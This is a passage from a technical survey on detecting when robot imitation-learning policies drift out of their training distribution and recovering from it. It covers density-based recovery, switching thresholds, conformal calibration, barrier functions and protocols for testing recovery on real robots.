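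Lin and colleagues avoid the problem of scale by setting their lower and upper limits for guidance at fixed percentiles of the distances between each stage's demonstration codes and its targets. The same percentile can then give a tight limit during a precise insertion and a loose one while the arm crosses open space. Lin and colleagues still calibrate the percentiles for each task, so their method reduces tuning but does not eliminate it.

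### Separate thresholds for starting and stopping

A switch with two thresholds prevents rapid alternation by making recovery continue until the state is clearly familiar. Feng, Rubio-Solis and colleagues (2026), in *DUGM-R*, use one on a small wheeled robot that drives among pedestrians. Their switch responds to collision risk instead of training density, but the same rule works for either. A network produces a score r for the risk that the base policy will cause a collision within about four seconds. The controller then chooses

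π_R if r ≥ 0.634,
π if r ≤ 0.317,
and otherwise the policy already in control.

If the score hovers around 0.6 after recovery has started, the recovery policy stays in control. If the score measures density instead of risk, recovery starts below a low threshold and stops above a higher one. The gap between the two thresholds should be wider than the usual noise in the score. This gap also moves the handover away from the edge of the covered region.

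Feng and colleagues chose the starting threshold on held-out runs of the base policy. A candidate had to detect at least 90% of the dangerous cases, raise false alarms in at most 25% of the safe ones, and give at least half a second's warning on average. Among qualifying candidates, they preferred those with fewer false alarms. The chosen threshold detected 90.0% of the dangerous cases, with a false-alarm rate of 1.14%. They set the return threshold to half the starting threshold and do not report testing other ratios.

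The recovery policy is also penalized during training if the base policy collides or runs out of time after a handover. This teaches the recovery policy to leave the robot where the base policy can finish, which a low risk score alone doesn't ensure.

In 90 simulated tasks, recovery reduced the collision rate from 25.6% to 13.3% and raised the success rate from 68.9% to 76.7%, while timeouts rose from 5.6% to 10.0%. In 24 runs on a real TurtleBot3, collisions fell from five to one, but successes rose only from 19 to 20, because the other three runs with recovery reached the goal after the time limit. These results support the recovery system as a whole, but they don't show how much the second threshold contributed, because Feng and colleagues did not test a single-threshold version.

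Two thresholds can also leave the robot stuck in recovery. If the recovery policy moves toward higher density but stops at a local maximum below the return threshold, the base policy never regains control. The return threshold must therefore be lower than any density peak at which a useful recovery could end, and recovery needs a time limit in case it stops below that threshold.

### How demonstrations move the boundary

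Even a well-chosen threshold depends on which demonstrations the detector learned from. *REACH* (Ke, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a detector to identify unfamiliar action sequences and steer a diffusion policy away from them. The detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error indicates an unfamiliar input, so the robot retreats before trying again.

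The supplement to *REACH* compares three kinds of training data: demonstrations by proficient operators, demonstrations by multiple operators, and paired successes and failures. Changing the data moves the boundary between in-distribution and OOD states, which changes when recovery starts. For example, suppose one operator always approaches a cup from 10 cm above, while a group of operators starts anywhere from 5 to 20 cm. A detector trained on the single operator's demonstrations may trigger recovery when the gripper is at 18 cm, while one trained on the group's demonstrations may not.

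A wider boundary is appropriate if the base policy learned from the same varied demonstrations. But it is dangerous if the detector's data include unlabeled failures, because recovery may then never start when the robot drops an object.

The boundary may matter less for success than this suggests. In three simulated tasks, the versions of REACH labelled for proficient and multiple operators had success rates within one percentage point of each other at the same guidance strength. But the supplement gives no measure of how far the boundary moved between versions, so the two detectors may have behaved almost identically.

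On a real robot, the detector raised the success rate from 26% to 35% for opening a drawer and from 31% to 38% for folding clothes. The robot also made about three times as many repeated attempts at the difficult points. The supplement doesn't give the number of trials.

### What a false alarm costs

False alarms matter most when the base policy is already good, because most runs then have nothing to gain from recovery. Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, give the balance as

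change in success rate = cF − bS,

where F and S are the shares of runs that fail and succeed without recovery, c is the fraction of failures that recovery rescues, and b is the fraction of successes that it ruins. In one set of simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 124 times as often as it failed. Ruining 1% of its successes would have cost more than rescuing every failure could gain.

Backtrack uses a small network to predict from the base policy's internal activity whether the run will fail. If the predicted probability exceeds a threshold, the arm retraces its recent movement and the base policy tries again. In a test on 2,772 recorded runs of π0.5, of which 135 had failed, a threshold of 0.99 flagged 80% of the failures and 2.0% of the successes, or about 108 and 53 runs. A threshold of 0.90 flagged 96% and 6.1%, or about 130 and 161 runs. Lowering the threshold thus catches about 22 more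 failures but adds about 108 false alarms. Assuming recovery affects the added runs as it does the others, the lower threshold raises the success rate only if recovery is at least five times as likely to rescue a flagged failure as to ruin a flagged success.

Landeg and Tambe then used the predictor to control the simulated robot on a set of long tasks, where π0.5 succeeded in 94.7% of runs without recovery. One version always retreated for 50 steps, and the other retreated for 50 to 150, stopping once the predicted probability of failure fell below 0.2. The table gives the change in success rate in percentage points.

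| Starting threshold | Fixed retreat | Retreat with a return threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | +0.8 | −1.9 |
| 0.95 | +0.3 | −1.7 |
| 0.99 | +1.6 | +0.9 |
| 0.995 | +0.8 | +0.6 |

A return threshold therefore does not guarantee better results. Landeg and Tambe suggest that long retreats used too much of the task's time limit when alarms were frequent. With another base policy, π0-FAST, a starting threshold of 0.90 gave the best result with shorter retreats (+7.1 points) and the worst with longer ones (+0.8), so a builder should tune the threshold and recovery length together.

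### A calibration procedure

Before fitting the density or storing the expert codes, the builder should set aside some complete demonstration runs. Neighbouring steps in a run are nearly identical, so splitting a run between fitting and testing would make the detector look better than it is. The builder then runs the detector on each held-out run and records the highest OOD score. If the detector uses a density, the builder records the lowest value instead, and the inequalities below reverse.

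The next choice is an acceptable false-alarm rate α per run. A per-step rate can be misleading. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, 87% of 200-step runs would contain at least one.

A method called conformal prediction turns α into a threshold. With n held-out runs, the builder sorts their highest scores and takes the one at position

k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

counting from the lowest and rounding up. For 39 runs and α = 5%, k is 38, so the threshold is the second-highest score. A new run like those 39 then has at most a 5% chance of exceeding it. At least 19 runs are necessary for a 5% rate.

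*Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (Firouzkouhi, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann, 2025) uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask an expert for another label. It scores each state by its distance to the K-th nearest expert state, so when K is above 1, a single stray recording can't make a state count as familiar. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* applies conformal prediction to failure detection, using only data from successful runs.

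The guarantee covers only runs that resemble the held-out demonstrations, and the base policy doesn't move exactly like the demonstrator. The builder should therefore run the base policy a few dozen times with recovery switched off and record the detector's scores. If many successful runs exceed the threshold, a second set of successful runs can replace the demonstrations in calculating it.

A low false-alarm rate doesn't show that the detector catches real problems, so the builder next tests it with deliberate displacements. The builder moves the gripper or object by distances such as 2, 5, 10 and 20 cm in several directions and lets the base policy continue without help. The starting threshold should be above the scores of most trials in which the policy finishes the task and below the scores of most trials in which it fails. If the two groups overlap heavily, no threshold can separate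 them, and the builder needs a better score. For example, a score based only on the gripper's position can't detect that someone has moved the cup.

The same trials help set the return threshold, which should lie well within the range where the base policy usually succeeds. Half the threshold for starting recovery is a reasonable first guess for a distance or risk score, but not for a log-density, which can be negative.

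The score should stay below the return threshold for several consecutive steps before the handover. Lin and colleagues use a similar rule to prevent a brief prediction error from moving the program to the next stage of the task. If an unfamiliar state has a 10% chance of looking familiar at each step and these errors are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in 100,000. Camera errors often last for several images, so the real protection is weaker. At ten steps a second, waiting five steps takes half a second, during which the recovery policy can carry the robot further into the familiar region.

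The builder should then run the complete system from both displaced and ordinary starts and adjust the thresholds based on how many tasks the robot finishes. The final comparison should use starts that were not used for this adjustment. With π0.5, Backtrack's gain was 1.6 points across all the random seeds tested, but only 0.7 on the seeds that Landeg and Tambe had not used to choose the settings.

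Their controller also ignores new alarms for a set number of steps after each retreat, so the base policy has time to make progress, and it allows at most three retreats per run. After the third retreat, the base policy continues alone in simulation until time runs out. On a real robot, it is safer to stop the arm and call a person.

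## When familiar states do not lead to a finished task

Following the density gradient assumes that states the data covers more densely are better for continuing the task. In the YuMi displacement test, the gripper always got back to its training data, yet 30% of the runs still failed. Weaknesses in the base policy can explain some of these failures, but density can also mislead, because it measures how often the demonstrators were in a state, not how likely the robot is to finish the task from there. Uncertainty objectives have the same weakness, as the arm stuck between two USB ports showed.

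### Pauses in the demonstrations

A camera records at a fixed rate, so the number of recorded states in a place is proportional to the time the demonstrator spent there. At ten images a second, a gripper moving at 20 cm per second is recorded once every 2 cm. If the demonstrator then holds it above a cup for two seconds to line up the grasp, the camera records 20 states in one spot, so the density there is roughly 20 times as high as along the path.

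After a push, the gradient tends to bring the gripper to this hovering point, where it may stay. Suppose the operator's action was zero in those 20 states and a 2 cm step down in the next. The 21 images look almost the same, so a policy trained on squared error outputs roughly the average of the 21 actions, a step down of about 1 mm. Even a weak pull from the recovery policy can cancel that step. The symptom is that the robot returns promptly and then hovers while its density score stays high.

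The mixture that Gao and colleagues fit gives most weight to places where the object rests. This can help in tasks like Push-T, where every demonstration pushes the block to the same target, so a density peak there would pull the block towards the goal. But if a cup always waits on a tray while the robot fetches a lid, the tray becomes a peak too.

Resampling the demonstrations by distance travelled before fitting the density, for example by keeping one state per centimetre, can reduce the effect. The resampled data must still include the steps where the gripper opens or closes, because they advance the task even though the gripper stays in place. Removing idle steps from the base policy's training data also makes the policy less likely to stall after the handover.

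### Local maxima

A single unusual demonstration can create a small density peak that traps the robot. Suppose 99% of the recorded positions are centred at 0 and 1% at 50 cm, both with a standard deviation of 5 cm. A gripper pushed to 60 cm moves back to the small peak at 50 cm and stops, although the density there is only a hundredth of that at the main peak. The symptom is that the recovery policy outputs almost no movement while the density is still below the threshold for handover.

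In this example, widening the bumps to a standard deviation of 12.5 cm removes the small peak, so the gradient leads all the way to the main one. Wide bumps describe the demonstrated path less precisely, so the program can start with wide ones and narrow them as the gripper gets closer. It can also ignore peaks that rest on only one or two demonstrations, as long as the base policy doesn't depend on them. Switching to the log-density gradient does not help, because the logarithm has its peaks in the same places.

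### Wrong stages and blocked paths

A robot can return to a familiar position that belongs to another stage of the task. Reichlin and colleagues prevent this in a single pick-and-drop by giving the density network the gripper's state. In a task with two cups, however, the gripper is open both before it picks up the first cup and after it puts that cup down. A density based on the first camera image still has a peak where the first cup stood, so a push after the first delivery can send the gripper back to that empty spot.

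A robot with this problem repeats a step it has already completed or skips one. Dividing the demonstrations into stages, as Lin and colleagues do for guidance, solves this if the program tracks the current stage and moves back a stage when necessary, for example when the robot drops a cup during the return.

Obstacles can also block the way back, because the gradient does not account for them. If the gripper presses against a shelf while the recovery policy keeps commanding the same direction, the shelf is probably blocking its path. A motion planner can find a way around, but on a tabletop a fixed rule may be enough, such as lifting the gripper, moving it across and lowering it.

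### Dense states with no way to stay

A robot can also reach a state that is well covered by its training data but from which it cannot avoid leaving the data again. *Keeping learning-based control safe by regulating distributional shift* (Kang, 2022) compares this to a drone flying towards a tree. If the drone checks only the next moment, flying straight looks safe until it is too close to turn. Kang calls a state irrecoverable if it is still safe but every possible continuation ends in a crash.

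In *Lyapunov Density Models* (2022), Kang, Gradu and colleagues score a state and action by the lowest density that the robot must pass through from then on, assuming the best possible control:

G(s₀, a₀) = min over a₁, a₂, … of [ max over t ≥ 0 of −log P(sₜ, aₜ) ]

P(s, a) is the training density of a state and the action taken in it. A low G is good because of the minus sign. The maximum is the value at the most sparsely covered moment of one possible future, and the minimum is that value for the future whose sparsest moment is best covered.

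Suppose state A has a density of 5 but leads only to states with a density of 0.1, while state B has a density of 3 and the robot can stay there.

| State | Density now | Lowest density ahead | −log of density now | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0.1 | −1.6 | 2.3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | −1.1 | −1.1 |

A recovery policy that compares only densities prefers A, whereas one that compares values of G prefers B.

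To compute G, the program starts with −log P for every state and action and repeatedly applies

G(s, a) ← max{ −log P(s, a), min over a′ of G(s′, a′) },

where s′ is the next state. One update raises A's value from −1.6 to 2.3. If the sparse region were three steps away, it would take three updates. A controller can then allow only actions with G ≤ −log c, where c is the lowest acceptable density. For c = 1 the limit is 0, which permits B and rules out A.

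Checking the plain density several steps ahead does not solve the problem. Kang and colleagues construct an example in which a planner can go left or right and earns more reward by going right. The data covers every step the planner can foresee on the right, but just beyond those steps is a state where every action has a very low density. By then the data contains no action that leads back. For any planning horizon, they can build a dataset that places such a state just beyond it.

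### What the guarantee assumes

Kang and colleagues prove that if G is within the limit for the robot's starting state and action, some sequence of later actions keeps the density at c or above forever. The proof assumes that the current state and action fully determine the next state, so it doesn't cover a second push. It also requires an exact G, which depends on the true density and dynamics. The controller must keep choosing permitted actions, which an ordinary base policy may not do after the handover. Even if all this holds, the robot only stays in-distribution, which, as Kang and colleagues note, doesn't guarantee that the learned policy or model is accurate.

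For recovery, the condition on the starting state matters most. In a state where no action has a density above 0.01, G is at least 4.6 whatever the robot does, because G is a maximum that includes the present moment. A route back to a density of 5 can therefore have the same score as staying at 0.01. Kang and colleagues designed G to keep a robot inside its data, and it cannot rank routes back for a robot that is already outside. A builder could instead use G to choose a destination from which the robot can stay within the data, and use another method to find the route.

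G doesn't correct for pauses either, since a place where demonstrators stood still is one of the easiest to stay in. Kang and colleagues saw this with a simulated one-legged hopper. With a low density threshold it fell over, with a medium one it hopped to its target, and with a high one it stood still, which kept it in-distribution but did not accomplish the task.

How often dense states are traps depends on how the data was collected. Kang and colleagues show this with a simple system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. The system could remain in only a small part of the densest region when the data came from random actions, but in most of it when the data came from a stabilising controller. Demonstrations by a competent operator should therefore contain fewer traps than random exploration. A slow arm that can stop almost anywhere probably also needs G less than a drone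 or a walking robot does.

In practice, a neural network has to learn G from recorded transitions. The bound on its average error is proportional to R, the largest factor by which the robot can raise the density of its state from any recorded starting point. The bound is therefore weakest for systems that can return from very low-density states. With R = 100, a fitting error of 0.01 and a discount factor of 0.99, the bound allows an error of 100 in the log-density, which is too large to be useful.

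The learned version still worked in three simulated tasks: moving the hopper, landing a spacecraft and controlling a virtual patient's blood sugar. In each, a planner limited by G earned more reward than one limited by the plain density, one limited by ensemble disagreement or one with no limit. Kang and colleagues did not test it on a physical robot.

### Barrier functions learned from images

Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, apply a related idea to robots that see only camera images. They train a function B to be positive for familiar codes and negative for others. At each step, a filter executes the action closest to the base policy's proposal that satisfies

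dB/dt + γ(B) ≥ 0,

where γ is an increasing function that is zero at B = 0. Take γ(B) = B, with time in seconds. At B = 0.5, the robot may choose an action that lowers B by up to 0.5 per second, but at B = 0.1 by only 0.1. It can approach the edge of the data more and more slowly without crossing it.

Satisfying the same condition would also bring a displaced robot back. For example, at B = −0.5, the condition requires B to rise by at least 0.5 per second. But Castañeda and colleagues train the condition only on recorded states and actions, so nothing ensures that B is accurate or that a suitable action exists in the unrecorded states a push might lead to.

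The training data has no unfamiliar states, so the program creates some. It draws random actions in recorded states, keeps those that a cloned policy would be unlikely to take, and predicts the state each would lead to one time step later. These predicted states lie just outside the data, so they help the network learn where the data ends but teach it little about large displacements.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on a simulated robot crossing a room with an obstacle and on a simulated car in a corridor. In each task, the unfiltered policy headed straight for its goal or straight ahead. The table gives the share of time the robot or car spent in a collision or, in the room, outside the walls. For the other two filters, it shows the best result from three published thresholds.

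| Filter | Room | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| Ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |
| Density of actions | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |

The action-density filter also changed the policy's commands much more, even though its density model received the robot's true state instead of images. These differences are large but come from only 20 simulated runs per task. Castañeda and colleagues say their filter has no formal guarantee, because training enforces the conditions only at a limited number of points. The method also assumes that the demonstrations contain no state from which failure is already certain.

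Both the room and the corridor filters depend on a learned dynamics model, which can predict an escape that doesn't exist. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example with a simulated car. The training data never showed the car entering one of the two forbidden areas. When the model predicted what would happen if the car drove into that area, the car jumped to a safe place outside it. The predicted code looked familiar, so checking that code alone would have missed the danger. They therefore measure the uncertainty of each predicted transition and treat any transition above a calibrated threshold as a failure that the robot must avoid. They tested this in simulation and on a Franka arm, including in the block-stacking game Jenga.

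### When only part of the scene returns

A recovery can meet its own success criterion and still leave the base policy with an unfamiliar image. *Dreaming the Unseen* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated robot has to move a mug from a coffee machine to a target. A script shifts both the mug and the machine by 20 cm during the run. After the gripper follows and grasps the mug, the script moves the arm and the mug back by 20 cm but leaves the machine in its shifted position.

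Dream Diffusion Policy (DDP) handles a displaced object by ignoring the camera. It combines a diffusion policy with a dynamics model that predicts the next image codes. When the real codes differ too much from the predicted ones, the policy receives the predicted codes instead and continues as if nothing had moved. In three tasks, bringing the object back restores the view, so the policy returns to the real camera images. In the coffee task, the displaced machine keeps the view unfamiliar, so DDP has to finish the task from predictions.

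DDP builds on a policy called DP3, which lacks DDP's dynamics model. Without any recovery, DP3 and two competing policies all scored 0% on the coffee task after the shift. The table gives averages over ten simulated tasks, including this one.

| Condition | Success rate |
|---|---|
| DDP's base policy, nothing displaced | 93.0% |
| DDP's base policy, objects displaced | 1.3% |
| DP3 with the gripper shifted to follow the object | 23.9% |
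| DDP with the same shift and predicted codes | 73.8% |
| DDP on predicted codes after the first steps, nothing displaced | 61.4% |

Putting the gripper in the right place relative to the object was therefore not enough when the camera still showed an unfamiliar scene. This agrees with the poor results of the fixed-camera policy in Ma and colleagues' experiment. The last row shows that working without the camera can reduce performance, even in a familiar scene.

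The simulated results are optimistic because the script was given the time and distance of the objects' movement and chose the moment of return. In tests on a Franka arm, the program had to estimate the displacement itself. DDP succeeded in 25 of 30 trials, compared with one of 30 for DP3 with the gripper shifted. The three tasks included pouring tea and stacking blocks. Stacking was the hardest, and DDP succeeded in six of its ten trials. The system has to start from a familiar scene, and it copes poorly with further disturbances or a slipping grasp because the policy works from predictions and cannot detect, for example, that the gripper has dropped the mug.

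If the base policy fails soon after the handover even though the recovery system's score looks good, the scene may have been only partially restored. The program should therefore check all of the base policy's inputs before handing over, for example with the latent OOD score of the whole image. If that score stays high after the object has returned, the builder can have the robot restore more of the scene, use a camera view that excludes the unfamiliar part, or let the policy continue from predictions.

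### Likely actions in unlikely states

Some methods use density to choose among actions, which says nothing about how familiar the current state is. The two densities are related by

P(s, a) = ρ(s) π(a | s),

where ρ(s) is the training density of the state and π(a | s) is how likely the policy is to choose the action in that state. An action can be very likely in a state that the training data doesn't cover at all.

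*KDPE* (Rosasco, Ceola and colleagues, 2025) uses the density over actions. For each camera image, it draws 100 action sequences from a diffusion policy. It fits a density to the eighth actions of all 100 sequences, since the eighth is the last action the robot will execute before planning again, and chooses the sequence whose eighth action has the highest density. This filters out odd samples that could take the robot into states unlike its training data.

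In simulation, the method raised the average success rate from 84.9% to 88.2% with one network design and from 79.3% to 81.2% with another. Choosing the least likely sequence instead lowered both rates to about 71%. On a real Franka arm, the success rate rose by 2 to 10 percentage points in four tests, although the 10-point gain was one extra success in ten trials. The method prevents some errors with little delay, since drawing and comparing the extra samples adds only 16 milliseconds per decision.

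The same filter can remove the actions a displaced robot needs. Suppose a gripper has missed a cup, and 90 of the 100 sampled sequences continue as if it were holding the cup while 10 back away. If the 90 are similar to one another, KDPE chooses one of them every time. An ordinary diffusion policy draws one sequence at random, so it has a 65% chance of backing away at least once in ten decisions. Rosasco and colleagues list this as a failure mode and note that less likely trajectories can help a robot recover from OOD states.

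They suggest detecting such situations and selecting the trajectory differently. A builder could use KDPE while the state is familiar. Once the OOD score exceeds its threshold, the builder could instead choose the sample that a dynamics model predicts will lead closest to the expert data. Always choosing unlikely actions would be worse than not filtering, as the drop to 71% shows.

### Displacements that no return can repair

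Some disturbances leave the robot with no way back to a familiar state. It cannot mend a broken cup, put spilled water back into a glass or find a part that someone has taken away. The recovery policy may still run, for example by pushing the pieces of the cup to where it used to stand. This failure can be recognized when the density does not rise even though the robot carries out its commands correctly. Only the time limit on recovery will then end the attempt.

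It is better to prevent such failures. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) trains a classifier to recognise failures from encoded images and uses a learned dynamics model to work out which states lead to them. Seo and colleagues build on this method and give spills and toppled blocks as examples of failures that are hard to define with a formula. Their filter replaces the policy's action before the robot reaches a state where failure is unavoidable.

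If the robot is damaged, returning it to a familiar state may not help it finish the task. If a motor has weakened, for example, the arm can reach a familiar position, but the base policy's next commands move it less than they did in training, so it may soon leave the states covered by the training data again. Repeated recoveries from the same place are a sign of this problem. The robot then needs repair or a retrained policy.

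A changed goal is harder to notice, because every state may look familiar. Reichlin and colleagues never moved the large cylinder into which the robot drops the small one. If someone moved it, the density for a closed gripper would probably still lead the robot to the large cylinder's old position, and the base policy might drop the small cylinder on the bare table. An OOD score that covers only the gripper and the small cylinder would not detect the change. The program therefore needs to check separately that the goal is where it was in the demonstrations. If the goal will move regularly, the builder has to collect demonstrations with different goal positions, since the old data doesn't show how the task changes with the goal.

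## Testing recovery on real robots

To test recovery, the builder puts the robot into a state known to be unfamiliar to the policy, with recovery switched on in some runs and off in others. The runs without recovery are needed because a good base policy may handle a push without help. The builder records whether the robot returns to a familiar state and, separately, whether it finishes the task, since a gripper can return to a familiar position and still drop the cup.

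### Choosing the disturbance

Pushing the gripper by hand is the simplest test because the objects stay where they were. But a person can't push it exactly the same distance each time, and their arm may still be in the camera image when recovery starts. A program can make the displacement repeatable by pausing the base policy at a chosen step, moving the gripper a set distance in a set direction and then returning control to the policy. This scripted movement doesn't reproduce the force of a real push, which can twist a held object in the gripper, so the tests should also include some pushes by hand.

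The timing of a displacement matters as well as its distance. Reichlin and colleagues displaced the YuMi's gripper at the beginning of the task, when it held nothing, so their results don't show what would happen if someone bumped the arm while it was carrying the cylinder. Repeating the same displacement during the approach and again during the carry would cover both cases.

Displacing an object tests whether the system can bring it back to a familiar position or work with it at the new one. It is weak evidence of how the robot copes with a push to the arm. Gao and colleagues placed a bottle outside the familiar region before the run began. Moving the object during the run is a harder test, especially for a system that locates it only at the start.

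An unusual starting pose is the easiest disturbance to repeat, since the robot can drive itself to recorded joint angles. But the objects are still in place and the robot has no completed steps to lose, so success from altered starts may be a poor guide to recovery halfway through a task. Li and colleagues compared four policies on LIBERO-Plus, which alters the conditions before a run, and on their own benchmark, RoboRecover, which starts partway through a task, after something has gone wrong. Fast-WAM scored lowest of the four on LIBERO-Plus (51.5%) but second-highest on RoboRecover (54.0%). Cosmos-Policy scored 82.2% on LIBERO-Plus and 52.1% on RoboRecover. LIBERO-Plus also changes things such as the lighting and the instructions, so starting poses alone may not explain the change in ranking.

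Adding noise to the actions, as Sun and Song did in simulation, tests whether a policy can correct many small errors. These errors partly cancel, so if 40 of 100 steps each shift the gripper by about 1 cm in a random direction along one axis, the typical total shift is only √40 cm, or about 6 cm, even if the policy corrects nothing. A policy that tolerates this noise may still fail after a single 20 cm push. The noise also continues while the robot recovers, so it can spoil a precise insertion even after the robot has returned successfully. Using the same random seed gives every policy the same sequence of errors.

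The builder should test each kind of disturbance at several sizes, from one that the base policy usually handles to one from which recovery usually fails. Testing only one size can make a recovery method look much better or worse than it is.

### Using the same starts for every policy

Each policy should face the same list of starting states and disturbances. The operator can reproduce a starting state by overlaying a saved photograph on the live camera image and moving the objects until the two match. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a review, describes a reference protocol that uses such overlays. In this protocol, the researchers write down the success criteria before the first run, and someone who did not write them scores the results. The researchers also alternate the policies within one session without telling the operator which is running.

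Alternating runs with and without recovery matters because the light changes during the day, the gripper's pads wear down, and the operator gets better at resetting the scene. If all the runs with recovery come last, these changes look like effects of recovery. Recovery movements are often easy to recognise, so it may be impossible to keep an observer from knowing which policy is running. But the person placing the objects can work without knowing which policy comes next, and another person can score a photograph of the final scene.

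Tests should also include runs with no disturbance, because recovery can ruin runs that would have succeeded. Sun and Song's cup task had separate trials from ordinary starts, and steering did no harm in them. Their belt task varied the robot's pose and the board's position across all 40 trials and has only one overall success rate for each policy, so it doesn't show how steering affects runs from ordinary starts.

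### What to record

A success rate combines several things that can go wrong, so the builder should record them separately.

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
| Return to familiar states | Share of disturbed runs in which the robot comes within a set distance of the demonstrations and stays there |
| Time to return | Seconds from the end of the disturbance to the return |
| Task success after return | Share of the returned runs that finish the task |
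| False activations | Share of undisturbed runs in which recovery starts, and how many of them then fail |
| Collisions | Number of runs with unwanted contact, including runs that succeed |
| Human rescues | Number of runs in which a person stops or helps the robot, all scored as failures |

Suppose one system returns to in-distribution states in 95% of runs and finishes the task in 60% of those, while a second returns in 60% and finishes in 95% of those. If neither finishes without returning, both have a success rate of 57%. But the first needs a better base policy or handover, and the second needs a better recovery policy.

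Tests of whether a robot has returned to familiar states should use a different measure from the score that the recovery system tries to improve. Otherwise, a system with a faulty density estimate could pass by reaching a state that it wrongly rates as high-density. For a displaced gripper, the builder can use the joint sensors to measure its distance from positions demonstrated at the same stage of the task. For a displaced object, an extra camera can provide the measurement.

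Averaging return times over only the successful runs favours a system that manages only the easy returns, because runs that never return have no time to include. Reporting the share of all runs that have returned after one second, two seconds and so on avoids this.

The published physical trials mostly report task success. Reichlin and colleagues give rates for grasping and completing the task and state that the displaced gripper always returned, but they do not report return times, false activations, collisions or human rescues. Gao and colleagues' main result for the bottle is also a success rate. Sun and Song also plot the latent OOD score for example runs, which shows that a return can happen but not how often it does.

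Some researchers record harm as well as success in physical trials. In Feng and colleagues' TurtleBot3 runs, recovery prevented most collisions but added only one success, so the success rate alone would have hidden most of the benefit. Gupta and colleagues counted dropped screwdrivers and found that steering had made one task more hazardous. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that robotics papers often give too little information about trial counts, starting conditions, success criteria and failures.

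### A driving protocol as a template

*Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) proposes a test that fixes both the disturbance and the definition of recovery, but Kieto has not yet run it. Kieto trained a policy in CARLA, a driving simulator, on about 3.3 hours of autopilot driving and saw the car leave its lane and return. Because these were only observations, Kieto does not claim that the policy recovers reliably.

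The test places the car beside a point on the lane with position (x₀, y₀) and direction ψ₀. For a sideways offset Δy and a change of direction Δψ, the car starts at

(x, y, ψ) = (x₀ − Δy sin ψ₀, y₀ + Δy cos ψ₀, ψ₀ + Δψ).

The test offsets are 1, 2 and 3 m to either side, and the changes of direction are 0°, 15° and 30° either way, which makes 30 combinations. The autopilot's demonstrations began at most 0.25 m from the lane's centre and 3° from its direction, so the largest test offset is 12 times the largest starting offset in the training data, and the largest change of direction is 10 times the largest there.

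The car has recovered if it gets within 0.5 m of the lane's centre and 5° of its direction in five seconds or less, without a collision, and stays there for one second. The last condition excludes a car that swerves across the lane and leaves it on the other side. Kieto plans to report the recovery rate and the time to recover for each offset, which would show the offsets at which recovery fails.

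For a robot arm, the offsets could be 5, 10 and 20 cm. The gripper would count as recovered if it came within 2 cm of the demonstrated path within five seconds, without a collision, and stayed that close for one second. The right distances and times depend on the task, and the builder should set them before seeing any results. Testing thirty combinations 20 times each would take 600 runs per policy, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely on a robot. Testing three distances 20 times each, in varied directions, would take 60 runs.

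The template needs two additions for manipulation. Each run should continue after the return until the robot finishes the task or fails, because a robot can get back to the path and still fail the task. The list of displacements should also include zero, which Kieto's recovery offsets omit, although the paper proposes separate tests of ordinary driving.

### Rebuilding trouble halfway through a task

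Scheduled displacements are easy to repeat, but they may not resemble the bad states that a policy's own actions lead to. RoboRecover starts tests from such states, which a simulator recreates by replaying the recorded actions of a run that went wrong. The policy under test then takes over with an empty memory and the full time limit.

The benchmark has 2,000 cases, split equally between two simulated suites, RoboTwin and LIBERO. All the RoboTwin cases come from failed runs of four policies. Most of the LIBERO cases come from runs in which Li and colleagues added large random errors to the first 150 actions. People created some others by steering the simulated robot into trouble. Three annotators chose the point where each run went wrong for good, ignoring errors the policy later corrected.

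Replay can fail when a tiny difference in contact changes where an object ends up. Li and colleagues therefore compared each replay with the original run, requiring the gripper and objects to be within 2 mm of their original positions and the camera images to be almost identical. About 97% of cases passed.

The table gives success rates on the 200 LIBERO test cases, along with success from normal starts on the same tasks.

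| Policy | Normal start | Rebuilt trouble |
|---|---|---|
| π0 | 85.17% | 37.80% |
| π0.5 | 94.17% | 64.40% |
| Being-H0.5 | 91.67% | 46.80% |
| UnifoLM | 98.83% | 48.00% |
| Cosmos-Policy | 97.83% | 52.10% |
| Fast-WAM | 96.83% | 54.00% |

Fast-WAM's success rate fell by nearly 43 percentage points. Some policies dropped much less on RoboTwin, where X-VLA went from 54.33% to 49.83%, but X-VLA also failed often from normal starts. The size of each drop depends partly on which cases were selected, so comparing policies on the same cases is more useful to a builder. For comparison, a person who took over the simulated robot succeeded in 82% of 50 LIBERO cases.

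The source of the test cases can also bias a comparison. On RoboTwin, each policy recovered from only 15–20% of the cases that came from its own failures, while the best other policy recovered from 58–70% of them. Part of this gap arises because the annotators discarded deviations that the original policy had corrected by itself. Collecting test states only from the base policy's failures will therefore make almost any other controller look good. Adding scheduled disturbances or failures from other policies reduces the bias.

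The mix of test cases can change which policy ranks first. On RoboTwin, LingBot-VA had the highest average over all cases, at 59.50%, but Fast-WAM had the highest when each of nine kinds of trouble counted equally, at 55.62%. The builder should set the weight of each kind of trouble before the test, preferably according to how often it happens in use.

Li and colleagues also tested a simple recovery method that returns π0.5 to its state 30 steps before the point of trouble and restarts it there. This raised its success rate from 64.4% to 74.0%, and the rate was 77.0% when a monitor chose when to go back. The simulator can restore an earlier state exactly, but a real arm that retraces its path can't undo changes to objects, such as a cup that has fallen on the floor. All of these runs began in trouble, so the results don't show how often the monitor would trigger recovery unnecessarily in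 ordinary runs. Such false activations could be common, since a similar monitor for RoboTwin raised an alarm on 13% of the images recorded before anything had gone wrong.

RoboRecover has no physical trials. On a real robot, replaying the actions would rarely put the objects within 2 mm of their earlier positions. A builder can instead save the joint angles and take a photograph when a run goes wrong, then drive the arm back to those angles and place the objects by hand to match the photograph. This reproduces a stationary scene well enough for many tasks, but it can't reproduce the motion of an object that was slipping or falling.

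### Comparing recovery with retraining

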